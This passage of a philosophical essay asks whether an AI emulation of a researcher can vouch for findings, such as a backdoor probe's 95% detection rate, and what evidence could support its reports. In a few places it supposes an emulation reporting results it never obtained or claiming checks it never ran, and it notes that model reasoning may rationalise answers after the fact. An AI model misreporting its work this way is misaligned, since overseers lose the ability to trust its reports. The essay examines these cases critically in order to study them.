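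Sparrow and Flenady's main illustration is Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. They think AI outputs are like these squawks. The parrot is reliable, so a listener can infer that something red is nearby. But Brandom says that it works at most as a measuring instrument, which labels things without describing them. When a person says that something is red, her listener can adopt the claim and reason from it, and she is committed to what follows. The parrot's listener can reason only from the fact that its squawks go with red things.

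The parrot counts against Sparrow and Flenady's strongest claim, that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for them. A listener who has watched the parrot get it right a hundred times has good evidence that something is red when the parrot says so, though nobody has vouched for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow that someone may form beliefs by observing a machine over time, adding only that she is then responsible for those beliefs, and Hume could have agreed with that. If their argument works, it shows that the emulation's report is not testimony in the assurance theorist's sense, but the report could still be excellent evidence.

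They are more convincing about what vouching involves. Someone who vouches for a machine can't pass a challenge on to it. If he answers a critic with "the machine said so", he may excuse his own mistake, but he hasn't justified the claim. So if the third premise is true, the team's leader can't treat the emulation as the one who must answer the auditor's questions. She can ask it for reasons and repeat them, but then she is responsible for whether they are good reasons.

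Benson-Tilsen (2025) reaches a similar view in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* by considering what readers want from an author. Two people might publish the same text after different thinking, and a reader should respond to them differently. Readers want an author to stake some reputation on what she asserts and to answer questions as a witness would in court. They also want to trace claims to their source. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, it matters whether both heard it from Eve. Benson-Tilsen argues that a sentence from a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", so readers can get none of this from it.

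Some of these complaints concern what language models happened to lack in 2025. One of the essay's objections is that no mind behind the text is investigating, running experiments or correcting itself. An emulation that kept testing the probe, answered questions about it a week later and withdrew the figure after a bad result would do much of what the essay requires. It would still have to be something that can have a reputation at stake.

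### What it takes to assert something

Whether a machine can assert anything is a narrower question than whether it is a moral agent. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their job is to be true or informative, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. They think a language model with no training beyond pretraining fails the first condition, since its job is only to continue a text in a likely way. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first condition, but it fails the second.

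Butlin and Viebahn's idea of a sanction has three parts, which Williams and Bayne (2024) set out in *Chatting with Bots*. Hearers must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to their assessment, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. To show why the third part matters, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It is sensitive to its users' opinion of it, but no one would say that the button punishes it. They argue that current language models are in the same position because they have no interests. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about something in itself or its surroundings.

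An answer imitator may do worse on the first condition than an ordinary chatbot. If its builders trained it purely for fidelity, its outputs are meant to match what the researcher would write. At best, the output "the probe catches 95%" describes what she would say, not the probe. A chatbot trained to get facts right is closer to asserting the figure than a perfect imitation of her would be. The builders could also train the imitator for truth, but the two aims conflict wherever she would be wrong, and each error of hers that it corrects makes it less of an emulation.

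A step imitator could meet the first condition if its builders rewarded it for results that held up, and not just for working in her style, but it would probably still lack interests. A faithful brain emulation is the only one of the three with a good chance of meeting both conditions. The original expert would hate to mislead her colleagues, and a copy that reproduced how her brain works would behave as if it hated this too. Whether anything would really be bad for the copy depends on whether it is conscious, or on whether caring depends on how a mind works rather than on what it feels.

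Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are capable of proto-assertion, which falls between asserting and not asserting. Their example is a toddler who says "zoo!" when you ask what she did today. It is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she may only partly understand her words, has little idea of what you know, and isn't yet sensitive to her reputation. Chatbots usually defend their claims when challenged, and they often retract mistakes. There is also some evidence that they have internal states that work a little like beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether statements were true, and they could make the models treat false statements as true by pushing the activity along that direction.

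This describes half-formed abilities better than a yes or no would, but it doesn't give the team a partial assurance. A parent who hears "zoo!" learns where the child has been by combining the word with what he knows about her and the day's plans. He doesn't think she has vouched for it, and he wouldn't feel let down if she turned out to mean yesterday. The team could likewise learn a lot from a proto-asserter in the way reductionists describe.

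A model can also learn the rules of assertion without being subject to them. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on Moore's paradox, using sentences built from 200 different statements. An example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could be true, but it is absurd to assert, because someone who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it. The models mostly recognized the absurdity, and they also recognized that it disappears if the speaker is only reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning mode on, their acceptance of the paradoxical sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the speaker was reading aloud, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences.

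Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what it could itself say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker might be in when she said each thing. If the models judged the sentences by thinking about speakers, the two sets of answers should have matched, but they did not. In their written reasoning, the models mostly applied a remembered rule about the paradox. They seem to have learned this rule as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

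The models were judging an imaginary woman called Robin, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them vouches for what it says. It does show that the team can conclude little from correct usage. An answer imitator will never write "the probe catches 95% of backdoors, but I have no idea whether it does", because the researcher never would. It could avoid the sentence just as consistently without knowing whether the probe worked.

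### A body or a commitment

The third premise looks true of answer imitators and probably of step imitators. Whether it is true of a faithful brain emulation depends on *why* machines are not responsible, and the general agreement that they aren't does little to settle that. Two of the passages that Sparrow and Flenady quote in support of the premise differ on this point. Hakli and Mäkelä speak only of present-day robots and AI agents. Johnson says that computer systems can never be moral agents because they have no mental states, but whether a running copy of a brain has mental states is part of what is in dispute.

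Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation depends on how bodies express emotion. They argue that to hold something responsible, we must be able to imagine it feeling remorse and suffering punishment, and to imagine ourselves feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. Following Wittgenstein, they think these ideas make sense only if real remorse differs from a mere show of it, and that we learn to tell the two apart from people's faces, voices and movements. We can see from a wrongdoer's expression whether she is sorry or only annoyed at the consequences, but we couldn't see this in something that looks like a filing cabinet. Sparrow and Flenady hold that no amount of behaviour by a machine would establish that it really feels anything. They call the details controversial, but their main argument requires only that machines are not moral agents.

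Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, bases accountability on what a system can do. On his view, an AI system is accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. A person can break a promise and still be committed to keeping promises, and a machine can follow a rule without being committed to it. Someone committed to a norm is prepared to criticise herself when she falls short, accept criticism from others and try to do better.

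He looks for commitment in behaviour because he doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs and intentions off a model's internal states. Methods that seem to detect belief often stop working on a different task, or even when someone negates the sentence. In his test, the experimenter stipulates a goal and then changes the system's limits. A strategy is resource-rational if nothing else the system could do within its limits would serve the goal better. If the system changes its strategy so that it stays resource-rational under the new limits, it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity for that goal. He claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to the goal.

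The team could run such a test to see whether the emulation has the goal of reporting accurately on probes. If a probe catches 190 of 200 test networks, its true rate is probably between about 91% and 98%. If it catches 19 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. So if the team cut the number of test networks from 200 to 20, an emulation committed to accuracy would report a much wider range, while one that was merely in the habit of writing "95%" would write the same sentence both times.

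Fleig-Goldstein counts one system as more strongly committed than another if the second stops doing the best it can under every limit that makes the first stop, and under at least one more. Suppose one emulation reports carelessly only when it is short of time, and another does so either when it is short of time or when the prompt mentions that the team is hoping for good news. The first is more strongly committed to accuracy. A third emulation that reports carelessly only when the prompt mentions the team's hope can't be ranked against the first.

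The bodily and functional criteria give opposite results for a faithful brain emulation that runs on a server and communicates by text. On the bodily criterion, it makes no sense to hold the emulation responsible, because it has no face or voice. On the functional criterion, it is as accountable as the original expert, because it would adapt to having fewer test networks as she would, and would feel bad about its mistakes in whatever way a brain without a body can.

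The bodily criterion has trouble explaining this case. Engineers could connect the emulation's motor signals to a realistic model of the researcher's face, which would show everything her own face would. If that is enough to make the emulation responsible, then it can give its word about a probe only when someone has given it a rendered face. If it isn't enough, because the face is not flesh, then expression is not what makes a speaker responsible. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that people learn to recognise remorse in living human beings, and that the rendered face's expressions only derive their meaning from this. People may have learned the concept that way, but that doesn't mean it applies only to living human beings.

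The functional criterion, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system can be committed to any goal, including winning at chess. A chess program that searches as deeply as its clock allows, and changes its method when someone takes away memory, would have some degree of commitment to winning, but resenting it for losing would make no more sense than punishing the thermometer. He can answer that accountability needs a strong commitment to the *right* norms, such as honesty. But an emulation could be committed to accuracy without having committed itself to the team, just as the researcher may be scrupulous in a notebook that she shows to nobody. To give an assurance, the emulation would need to understand that other people will rely on what it says and accept that they may complain if it is wrong.

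A faithful brain emulation could probably do this, so the argument does not rule out its giving assurance. But it would also have to last long enough for someone to hold it to its word. An emulation that couldn't form memories, as most existing brain models can't, would soon forget what it had vouched for. If it couldn't remember its statement long enough to defend it, it would hardly have committed itself to anything. The team might also shut a copy down after it delivered its report, but that copy would be like the dying researcher, who really did give her word.

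### Speaking for the original

If an emulation can't give its own assurance, it might still pass on the assurance of the person it emulates. Nickel proposed in 2013 that machines speak as proxies. He imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour and is responsible for what she says there. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot has no obvious principal, meaning a person it speaks for, since no human is directly involved in producing its sentences. An emulation of a named researcher seems to avoid this problem, because everyone knows whose words it is meant to produce.

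But resembling someone doesn't give one the authority to speak for her. A friend who can predict that you would lend your neighbour your car still can't lend it for you. If the researcher never agreed that the emulation could speak in her name, she has taken no responsibility for the 95% figure, and it would be unjust to hold her to it. Even perfect fidelity would show at most that she *would* have given her word, and only after testing the probe, which she hasn't done. Benson-Tilsen argues that even if language models turned out to have minds, text that one of them generated would not be the testimony of the person who shares it.

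The researcher could give her permission in two ways. She might read the report, confirm that it is right and have the emulation send it. The assurance is then hers, and the emulation only delivers it. Or she might announce in advance that she stands behind whatever the emulation says about probes. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a similar arrangement, in which a police department stands behind the traffic fines that its AI system issues. This gives the team someone to complain to. But she can't have checked a figure that did not yet exist, so she has vouched only for the emulation's general reliability, and her word on that is a good reason only if she has tested it.

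Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty, which Williams and Bayne take up. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing himself. A spokesman with more freedom makes assertions about what his principal thinks, and people can sanction him if he gets this wrong. An emulation that reports a new result has no script, so it would have to be the freer kind of spokesman, and it would need the abilities that the appeal to a proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. Its assertion would also be false, because it would be telling the team what the researcher thinks about this probe, which she has never seen and has no view on.

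The builders are the other candidates for principal. Löhr argues that companies can't fill this role for systems that keep learning after customers receive them. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa. If you order chocolate through it and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if it is still learning your habits and fails to turn on the oven at six, Amazon has sold you a working product and doesn't owe you a hot dinner. Similarly, the emulation's builders might be liable for selling a defective research system without having promised anybody that this probe catches 95% of backdoors.

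Löhr thinks this leaves two options. Either we broaden our idea of responsibility so that chatbots can have some, or we admit that they don't speak, and then we have no words for what they do. He prefers the first. But ruling out the other candidates doesn't show that the machine must be responsible, since Nickel had already allowed that responsibility for artificial speech might lie "with nobody at all". We also have words for what chatbots do, since we already say that a clock tells the time without supposing that it has an obligation to be right.

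A faithful brain emulation would probably deny being anyone's proxy. It would remember being the researcher and would readily write "I". If she and the emulation are both active, each remembers making the claims she made before the scan, and perhaps both should answer for them. After the scan they are separate speakers, so if the emulation reports on the new probe, the researcher can correctly say that she never told anyone that.

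### Reports that nobody has vouched for

If the emulation gives no assurance and nobody gives one for it, the team might treat its report like a dial reading. A belief formed by relying on an instrument's output is called an instrument-based belief. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) describes three theories of how such beliefs can amount to knowledge. Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to answer objections to this. Ernest Sosa thinks the user builds up support for the instrument's reliability by using it. On Alan Millar's account, a driver knows that her tank is half full because the fuel causes the gauge to show this and she has learned to recognise what the gauge indicates.

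Freiman thinks none of the three fits a machine that talks. They deal with signs, such as a green light on a charger, and with whether the light and the user's eyes are reliable, whereas a conversational system produces statements. Testimony doesn't fit either, because the usual theories require a speaker who has intentions and whom others can judge as responsible and trust, not merely rely on. He therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for content that comes in ordinary language from a nonhuman source.

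In a later paper, *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) turns this into a definition. A person gets knowledge that p from a system by "AI-testimony" if:

- the system produces an output that states p, or from which someone can infer p;
- an AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved;
- the person experiences it much as she would experience another human's testimony that p;
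- p is true.

Under this definition, the emulation does not have to intend anything or be responsible for anything. Freiman directs questions of responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system, and leaves others to work out how those parties should share responsibility.

The definition is too broad as an account of knowledge because it doesn't require the system to be reliable. Suppose an answer imitator writes "95%" because the researcher's reports often contain that number, and the probe happens to catch 95% of backdoors. The report meets all four conditions, but the team has only been lucky. The condition about experience is also odd, because an imitation of a trusted colleague would meet it better than almost any other machine, whether or not anyone had tested the probe.

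The emulation's use of sentences also matters less than Freiman suggests. A thermometer that speaks the temperature aloud needs the same calibration as one with a dial. The important difference is that a thermometer reports only one quantity, so a few comparisons with a good thermometer show how far to trust it over its whole range. An emulation can make claims about probes, statistics, other people's papers and its own conduct, and the team may learn little about its reliability on one of these from its good record on another. Unlike a thermometer, the emulation can also give its reasons. If someone on the team can follow them, she can judge them for herself, and then it doesn't matter whether the emulation can give its assurance.

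A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), argues that inventing new concepts such as Freiman's does little to answer the practical questions. It recommends treating an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, the way scientists use one system to model another, while remembering that this is only a model. The team could then ask what it would ask about a new colleague, such as what she has got right before, whether she had access to the test networks and who else has checked her work. The advice is useful if the team also keeps track of where the comparison fails. For example, a clean record is some evidence that a colleague has a conscience, but hardly any evidence that an answer imitator has one.

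## What evidence supports an emulation's findings

Even if an emulation cannot give its word, the team may have good evidence that its reports are true. The most obvious evidence is the original researcher's record. Her colleagues have seen her get things right for years, and the emulation is supposed to answer as she would.

### Borrowing her record

The transfer argument runs as follows:

1. The original is usually right about questions of this kind.
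2. The emulation usually gives the answer she would give.
3. So the emulation is usually right about questions of this kind.

The conclusion is weaker than either premise, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let r be the probability that the original is right, and m the probability that the emulation's answer matches hers. If she is right and the emulation matches her, the emulation is right too. This can fail to happen only if she is wrong, which has probability 1 − r, or if the emulation departs from her, which has probability 1 − m. In the worst case these failures never overlap, so:

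Pr(the emulation is right) ≥ 1 − (1 − r) − (1 − m) = r + m − 1

With r = 0.95 and m = 0.97, the emulation is right at least 92% of the time. Out of 100 questions, the expert gets 95 right and the emulation answers three differently from her. In the worst case, all three are among the 95 she got right, which leaves the emulation with 92 correct answers.

In the ordinary case, the emulation's departures from her answers are unrelated to whether she is right. It then repeats a true answer about 92% of the time (0.95 × 0.97), which is hardly better than the worst case. It would do noticeably better only if its departures tended to correct her mistakes, and even then it could be right at most 98% of the time.

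The 92% figure is an average over the questions the builders used to measure m, so the bound may be lower for some kinds of question. Suppose 10% of those questions were new, meaning nothing she had written came close to answering them, and all the mismatches were among them. The emulation's answers then differ from hers on 30% of the new questions, so m for new questions is 0.70. If she is still right 95% of the time on them, the bound falls to 0.95 + 0.70 − 1, or 0.65. If she is right only 80% of the time, it falls to 0.50.

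A small test could easily miss the problem. If the builders ask 100 questions and only ten are new, seven matches on those ten are compatible with a true match rate on new questions anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

Most research questions are of the new kind, since the team could look up any answer that was already published. But the builders can most easily test the emulation on questions the researcher has already answered, where her writing helps it most. To measure m on a new question, they need her answer, which she can't give until she has done the research. By then the team can use her result instead of the emulation's.

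The builders can partly avoid this problem by training the emulation only on what she wrote before a certain date and then asking it about results she obtained later. This is probably the most useful fidelity test for the team. The test would still overstate the emulation's fidelity if other people had published similar results before that date, or if she wrote up only the projects that turned out as she expected.

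The expert's record also covers only the claims she chose to make. Suppose colleagues asked her 100 questions, and she answered 40, got 38 of those right, and said "I don't know" to the other 60. Her answers were right 95% of the time, but that is no evidence that an emulation would be right on the 60 questions she didn't answer. A fidelity test should therefore check whether the emulation says "I don't know" where she did.

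The transfer argument works best for a faithful brain emulation. It would copy how the expert reaches her answers, so there is no special reason for it to stop resembling her on new questions, provided it has the time, data and equipment she would have had. An answer imitator learns only from her answers, and she has not yet given any to new questions.

### How closely models match people

The best-known attempts to measure how closely an emulation resembles a person come from philosophy and social surveys. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, by continuing its training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without choosing the best. Twenty-five experts on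 Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five, and succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the experimenters had expected 80%.

The experts, who knew Dennett's work well, mistook a machine's answer for his about half the time, although each machine answer drew only about 12% of their choices on average. But m is about whether the model gives the answer Dennett would give, and an expert might choose a passage that sounded like him but expressed a view he rejected.

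*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared answers directly, and on a much larger scale. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, took part in experiments and played economic games for real money. The researchers then prompted a language model to answer as each person would, and asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later.

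The original version is known for one figure, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats: the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and now report simulations that run on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 core questions from the survey, they found these rates of agreement with each person's first answers:

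| Source of the prediction | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the scale that gave the 85% figure, the best of these simulations scores about 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5). Always giving the most common answer would score 75% on that scale without using any information about the person, so a score in the eighties or nineties is less impressive than it sounds.

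Peng and colleagues found that a simulation built from a person's demographic details tends to resemble people in general more than it resembles that person. When Park and colleagues repeated the tests, such simulations agreed 75% of the time with a simulation that had no information about the person, and only 61% of the time with the person. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed 64% of the time with the no-information simulation and 73% of the time with the person.

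An emulation of a researcher could have the same fault. If it answers as a typical interpretability researcher would, it will match her wherever she agrees with her colleagues, so its builders could report a high m without having captured anything that made her worth copying. They could check for this by scoring the emulation separately on questions where she and her colleagues disagree.

The model could use the interviews to retrieve an answer the participant had already given in another context, or to infer one. For example, someone who mentions being in school probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one scored question in ten and provide a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relied on what people in general tend to say. A researcher's papers would similarly help a model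 infer which statistical test she would choose, but the model could not learn from them how many backdoors a new probe will catch.

More information about a person did not make the simulations more accurate in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that used both interviews and surveys missed people's choices by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for those that used only demographic details. Predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they act when incentives change. A step imitator built from a researcher's account of her methods could have the same problem, because she may say that she always reruns an odd result when in practice she does so only if she has time.

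One part of the study comes closer to producing research findings, because the simulations took part in the same five social science experiments as the people and the researchers could compare the effects in each group. The simulations based on interviews and surveys put the five effects in nearly the right order of size, with a correlation of 0.92, but the median effect was 4.9 times too large. Someone who had used them in place of human participants would have learned roughly which effects were larger but not how large they were. A team that has to decide whether a probe catches 95% of backdoors or 70% needs to know the size.

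### Why matching her is not enough

The surveys asked people mostly about themselves. If a participant says that she has little confidence in Congress, the simulation's answer is right exactly when it matches hers. In such cases r is 1, apart from slips and changes of mind, so the bound r + m − 1 equals m.

The researcher's answer to a question about a probe does not determine how many backdoors the probe catches, so the team still needs r even with a perfect measurement of m. Estimating r requires comparing her claims with what turned out to be true, and no study of imitation makes that comparison.

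A fidelity test can also give the less reliable of two emulations the higher score. Suppose the researcher gets 95 out of 100 questions right. One emulation matches her on all 100, so it also gets 95 right. Another matches her on 97 and corrects three of her mistakes, so it gets 98 right. The second is more reliable, but the first has the better fidelity score, and builders who train for fidelity will make the second more like the first. If the team cares more about the probe than about how closely the emulation matches her, it needs evidence about the emulation's own reliability.

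### Signs that a novice can use

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. The team usually has one emulation to judge and no rival expert, but it can draw on the same sources.

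What a novice learns about a speaker can remove the justification for believing them. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. He seems justified in believing the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and isn't facing the road. A team is in the same position if it discovers that its emulation never had access to the test networks, however well the emulation imitates someone who did.

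Sometimes a novice can follow an expert's argument and see for himself that the conclusion is true, and then he no longer depends on the speaker. More often he can judge only how the speaker argues. If one expert rebuts every objection and her opponent never rebuts any, Goldman thinks this is some sign that she knows more, even to a novice who can't assess the rebuttals. Goldman is warier of quickness and smoothness, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both.

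For an answer imitator, even the better of these signs is weak. Magnus explains why in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), using Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a subject, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work. People usually pick up some of that ability while becoming fluent, so a reader can reasonably take it as a good sign if someone writes like a physicist. A language model can learn to write like a physicist without gaining the ability to do physics. An imitator that has learned how the original expert answers critics will nearly always produce something that looks like a rebuttal, and a novice can't tell whether it answers the criticism.

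An imitator's account of how it reached a result may also be unreliable. Marchal and colleagues point out that the written reasoning of current models can be a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. They also note that models often fail to separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, so an imitator's hedges are a poor guide to which of its claims to rely on.

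An obvious mistake is a good reason to distrust the rest of an answer, but a plausible answer is only a weak reason to believe it. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis in the philosophy of science, it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name is enough to show that the last two names are wrong. Similarly, the team learns much more if the emulation can't reply to another interpretability researcher's objection than if it replies fluently.

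Magnus argues that a chatbot could not be an authority, because it has only a model of how people talk and no separate connection to what they are talking about. His argument fits the systems he tested, mainly ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, better than it fits an emulation that runs code and receives the results. It is still a good reason to ask which parts of an emulation's report came from an experiment and which came from the model's prediction of what usually follows.

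Appraisals and credentials support an emulation directly only if somebody makes new ones for it. The researcher's doctorate and her standing among her colleagues are judgements about her, so they count for the emulation only through the transfer argument. Goldman allows novices to infer that people trained by proven experts are probably experts too, though he notes that some experts are better than others at passing on what they know, or stricter about whom they certify. The inference is plausible for a doctoral student partly because she has done research under supervision and faced examiners who could have failed her, whereas fine-tuning a model on her supervisor's papers involves neither supervised research nor examination.

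The original expert may be the best person to examine her emulation. She can set it problems she understands thoroughly and mark its work, which would give the team an appraisal of the emulation itself. She would be good at spotting where it departs from her, but less likely to notice mistakes she would have made too.

Interests and biases are often the easiest things for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The builders of an emulation have a similar interest in its fidelity score, so a score they measured themselves deserves the same caution. An answer imitator may have no interests of its own, but a faithful brain emulation would share the researcher's attachment to her own theories, though her colleagues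 already know what those theories are.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. He points out that a novice can sometimes check one without having known the answers beforehand, because a question may be beyond a novice at one time and easy at another. In 2000, only someone with the right training could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. A record of correct predictions like this shows that a person knew things when others could not have known them.

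The team can build a record like this for the emulation. A colleague plants backdoors in some networks and keeps the list secret until the emulation has said which networks contain them. The team can then count how often it was right without understanding its methods. Goldman adds that some successes are too specific to be luck, such as a doctor's choice of the right drug from tens of thousands. Naming the exact trigger phrase for a backdoor would be much stronger evidence than correctly saying whether a network has one, which a coin flip would get right half the time.

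A record of answers to questions the team could already answer is less useful. People often check a source on what they know and then trust it about the rest, a practice Magnus calls calibration. This is reasonable with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if the source became unreliable just where the reader's knowledge ends. With a chatbot it might not be a coincidence, since the chatbot and the reader may have learned the subject from the same widely read texts.

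His own experience with ChatGPT was worse. When he asked it directly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name, it said it had no information. When he asked first about the argument from inductive risk, a related and much more widely discussed topic, it answered fairly well but then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. Its answers on the related topic might have reassured a reader, but that same conversation also prompted the false answers about the thesis.

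Magnus adds that developers may change a chatbot between uses, so a good record can belong to a system that no longer exists. The team should therefore keep the version fixed while it collects a record, and should start again, at least in part, after an update. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of an emulation's findings are right, the team would need to check 59 in a row without finding an error, and those 59 would have to be a fair sample of the kind it plans to rely on.

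### Agreement among copies

Emulation seems to make agreement from other experts the easiest kind of evidence to obtain. A team that can run the emulation once can run it a hundred times, and if 95 of the runs endorse a finding, the result may look like a consensus.

Goldman had already considered something similar, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that they are intellectually "merely his clones". He uses a version of Bayes' rule to show that such followers add nothing. Let X be the fact that the first expert endorses a claim p, and Y the fact that the second does. The combined weight of their endorsements is:

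Pr(X and Y | p) ÷ Pr(X and Y | not-p) = [Pr(X | p) ÷ Pr(X | not-p)] × [Pr(Y | X and p) ÷ Pr(Y | X and not-p)]

The first bracket on the right is the weight of the first expert's endorsement alone, and the second is what the other expert adds. A blind follower always agrees with his guru, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and it has no effect. If he instead agrees 80% of the time whether p is true or false, the bracket still equals 1. His agreement adds evidence only if he would be less likely to agree when the guru was wrong.

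Two runs of an emulation are not quite like a guru and a follower, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may reason differently the second time. The second run's value as a check depends on how often it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose two independent checkers each miss 10% of the errors in an analysis. Together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the second checker is instead another run of the first and misses 80% of what the first run missed, together they miss 8%.

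The difference is just as large when the team decides whether to believe a particular analysis. Suppose that 20% of analyses like this one contain a serious error, and that the checkers never raise a false alarm. After one clean check, the chance of a serious error falls to about 2.4%. A second clean check lowers it to 0.25% if it comes from an independent checker, but only to 2.0% if it comes from a second run of the same emulation.

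Extra runs reduce the number of missed errors slowly. If each one caught a fifth of the errors that earlier runs had missed, the team would need 11 extra runs to match the two independent checkers. It would probably need more, since the errors that several runs miss are likely to be the ones the emulation is worst at detecting.

The 80% figure is only an illustration. The team can measure the actual figure for a given emulation by planting known errors in old analyses, running the emulation on each analysis twice, and calculating what share of the errors missed by the first run the second run also misses. Without this measurement, the team has no basis for treating agreement between runs as anything like a second opinion. Magnus thinks that consulting one chatbot several times, or several different chatbots, leaves a reader little better off than consulting one chatbot once.

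Disagreement between runs is more useful, because if two runs give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of questions, at least 10% of all their answers must be wrong. The team can work this out without knowing any of the right answers.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. She can reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment. Or she can start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. For the probe, a separate route would be to test it on new networks with different code, which would help somewhat even if the same emulation did it. Someone with different training could also check the analysis for objections the emulation missed.

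Emulating several researchers would help less than it seems to. Goldman warns that experts who have never influenced each other may still share a common influence, and emulations built on the same language model would share a very large one. Even with interviews and survey answers to work from, the survey simulations varied less from person to person than the real participants did, with a standard deviation 87% as large. A panel of emulated experts might similarly agree more often than the experts themselves would, and the team could mistake the model's contribution for the independent judgement of several people.

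### Testing the research itself

The most direct way to find out whether AI systems produce true findings is to give them research to do and have experts judge the results. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to reach agreed levels of competence in a field before they are widely used there, and suggest that experts could supervise the tests, verify the outcomes and try to make the system fail. Testing an emulated researcher this way would fill a gap left by the imitation studies, which assess likeness rather than research results.

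The judges would have to check the emulation's conclusions as well as whether its code works. An emulation might build and run a test of the probe without a mistake and still draw the wrong conclusion, perhaps because it planted only backdoors that are easy to detect.

Judges of this kind may be hard to find when a result is really new. Marchal and colleagues propose that evaluators should then look less at whether an output is accurate and more at the quality of the process behind it, including whether the claim is plausible and testable and whether the reasoning is consistent. They also want AI agents to state the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. These demands are sensible, but a false report can meet them all. The claim that a probe catches 95% of backdoors is plausible and testable, and its reasoning could be consistent, even if nobody has run the probe.

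Testability helps only if someone runs a test, though a small one may be enough. Outside mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, the team will usually have to test a sample. Even if it can't repeat the whole analysis, it may be able to plant backdoors in 20 fresh networks, without letting the emulation choose them, and count how many the probe finds. A probe that catches 95% of backdoors has a 74% chance of finding at least 19 of the 20, while one that catches 70% has less than a 1% chance. If the probe finds 19, the result favours 95% over 70% by about 55 to 1, whatever the team thinks of the emulation. It would only weakly favour 95% over 90%, because a probe that catches 90% would find at least 19 about 39% of the time.

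## What a sign-off from an emulation is worth

A good result on fresh networks would support the 95% figure, but it wouldn't show whether the emulation told the truth when it added, "I have checked this analysis and you can build on it." With that sign-off, the emulation reports that it checked the analysis, judges the work sound, and accepts responsibility for what happens when others rely on it.

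A person can check research, judge its quality, or take responsibility for it without doing the other two. A careful assistant may rerun every script and still have no opinion on whether the experiment was good. An experienced colleague may glance at a graph and rightly judge the work sound without checking anything. The head of a laboratory may take responsibility for a report she has never read.

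### Whether a check took place

On an evidential view, "I have checked this" has value only if the emulation tends not to say it when it hasn't checked. The check also matters on an assurance view, because on Moran's account a speaker who hasn't done the work gives only a bad reason to believe her.

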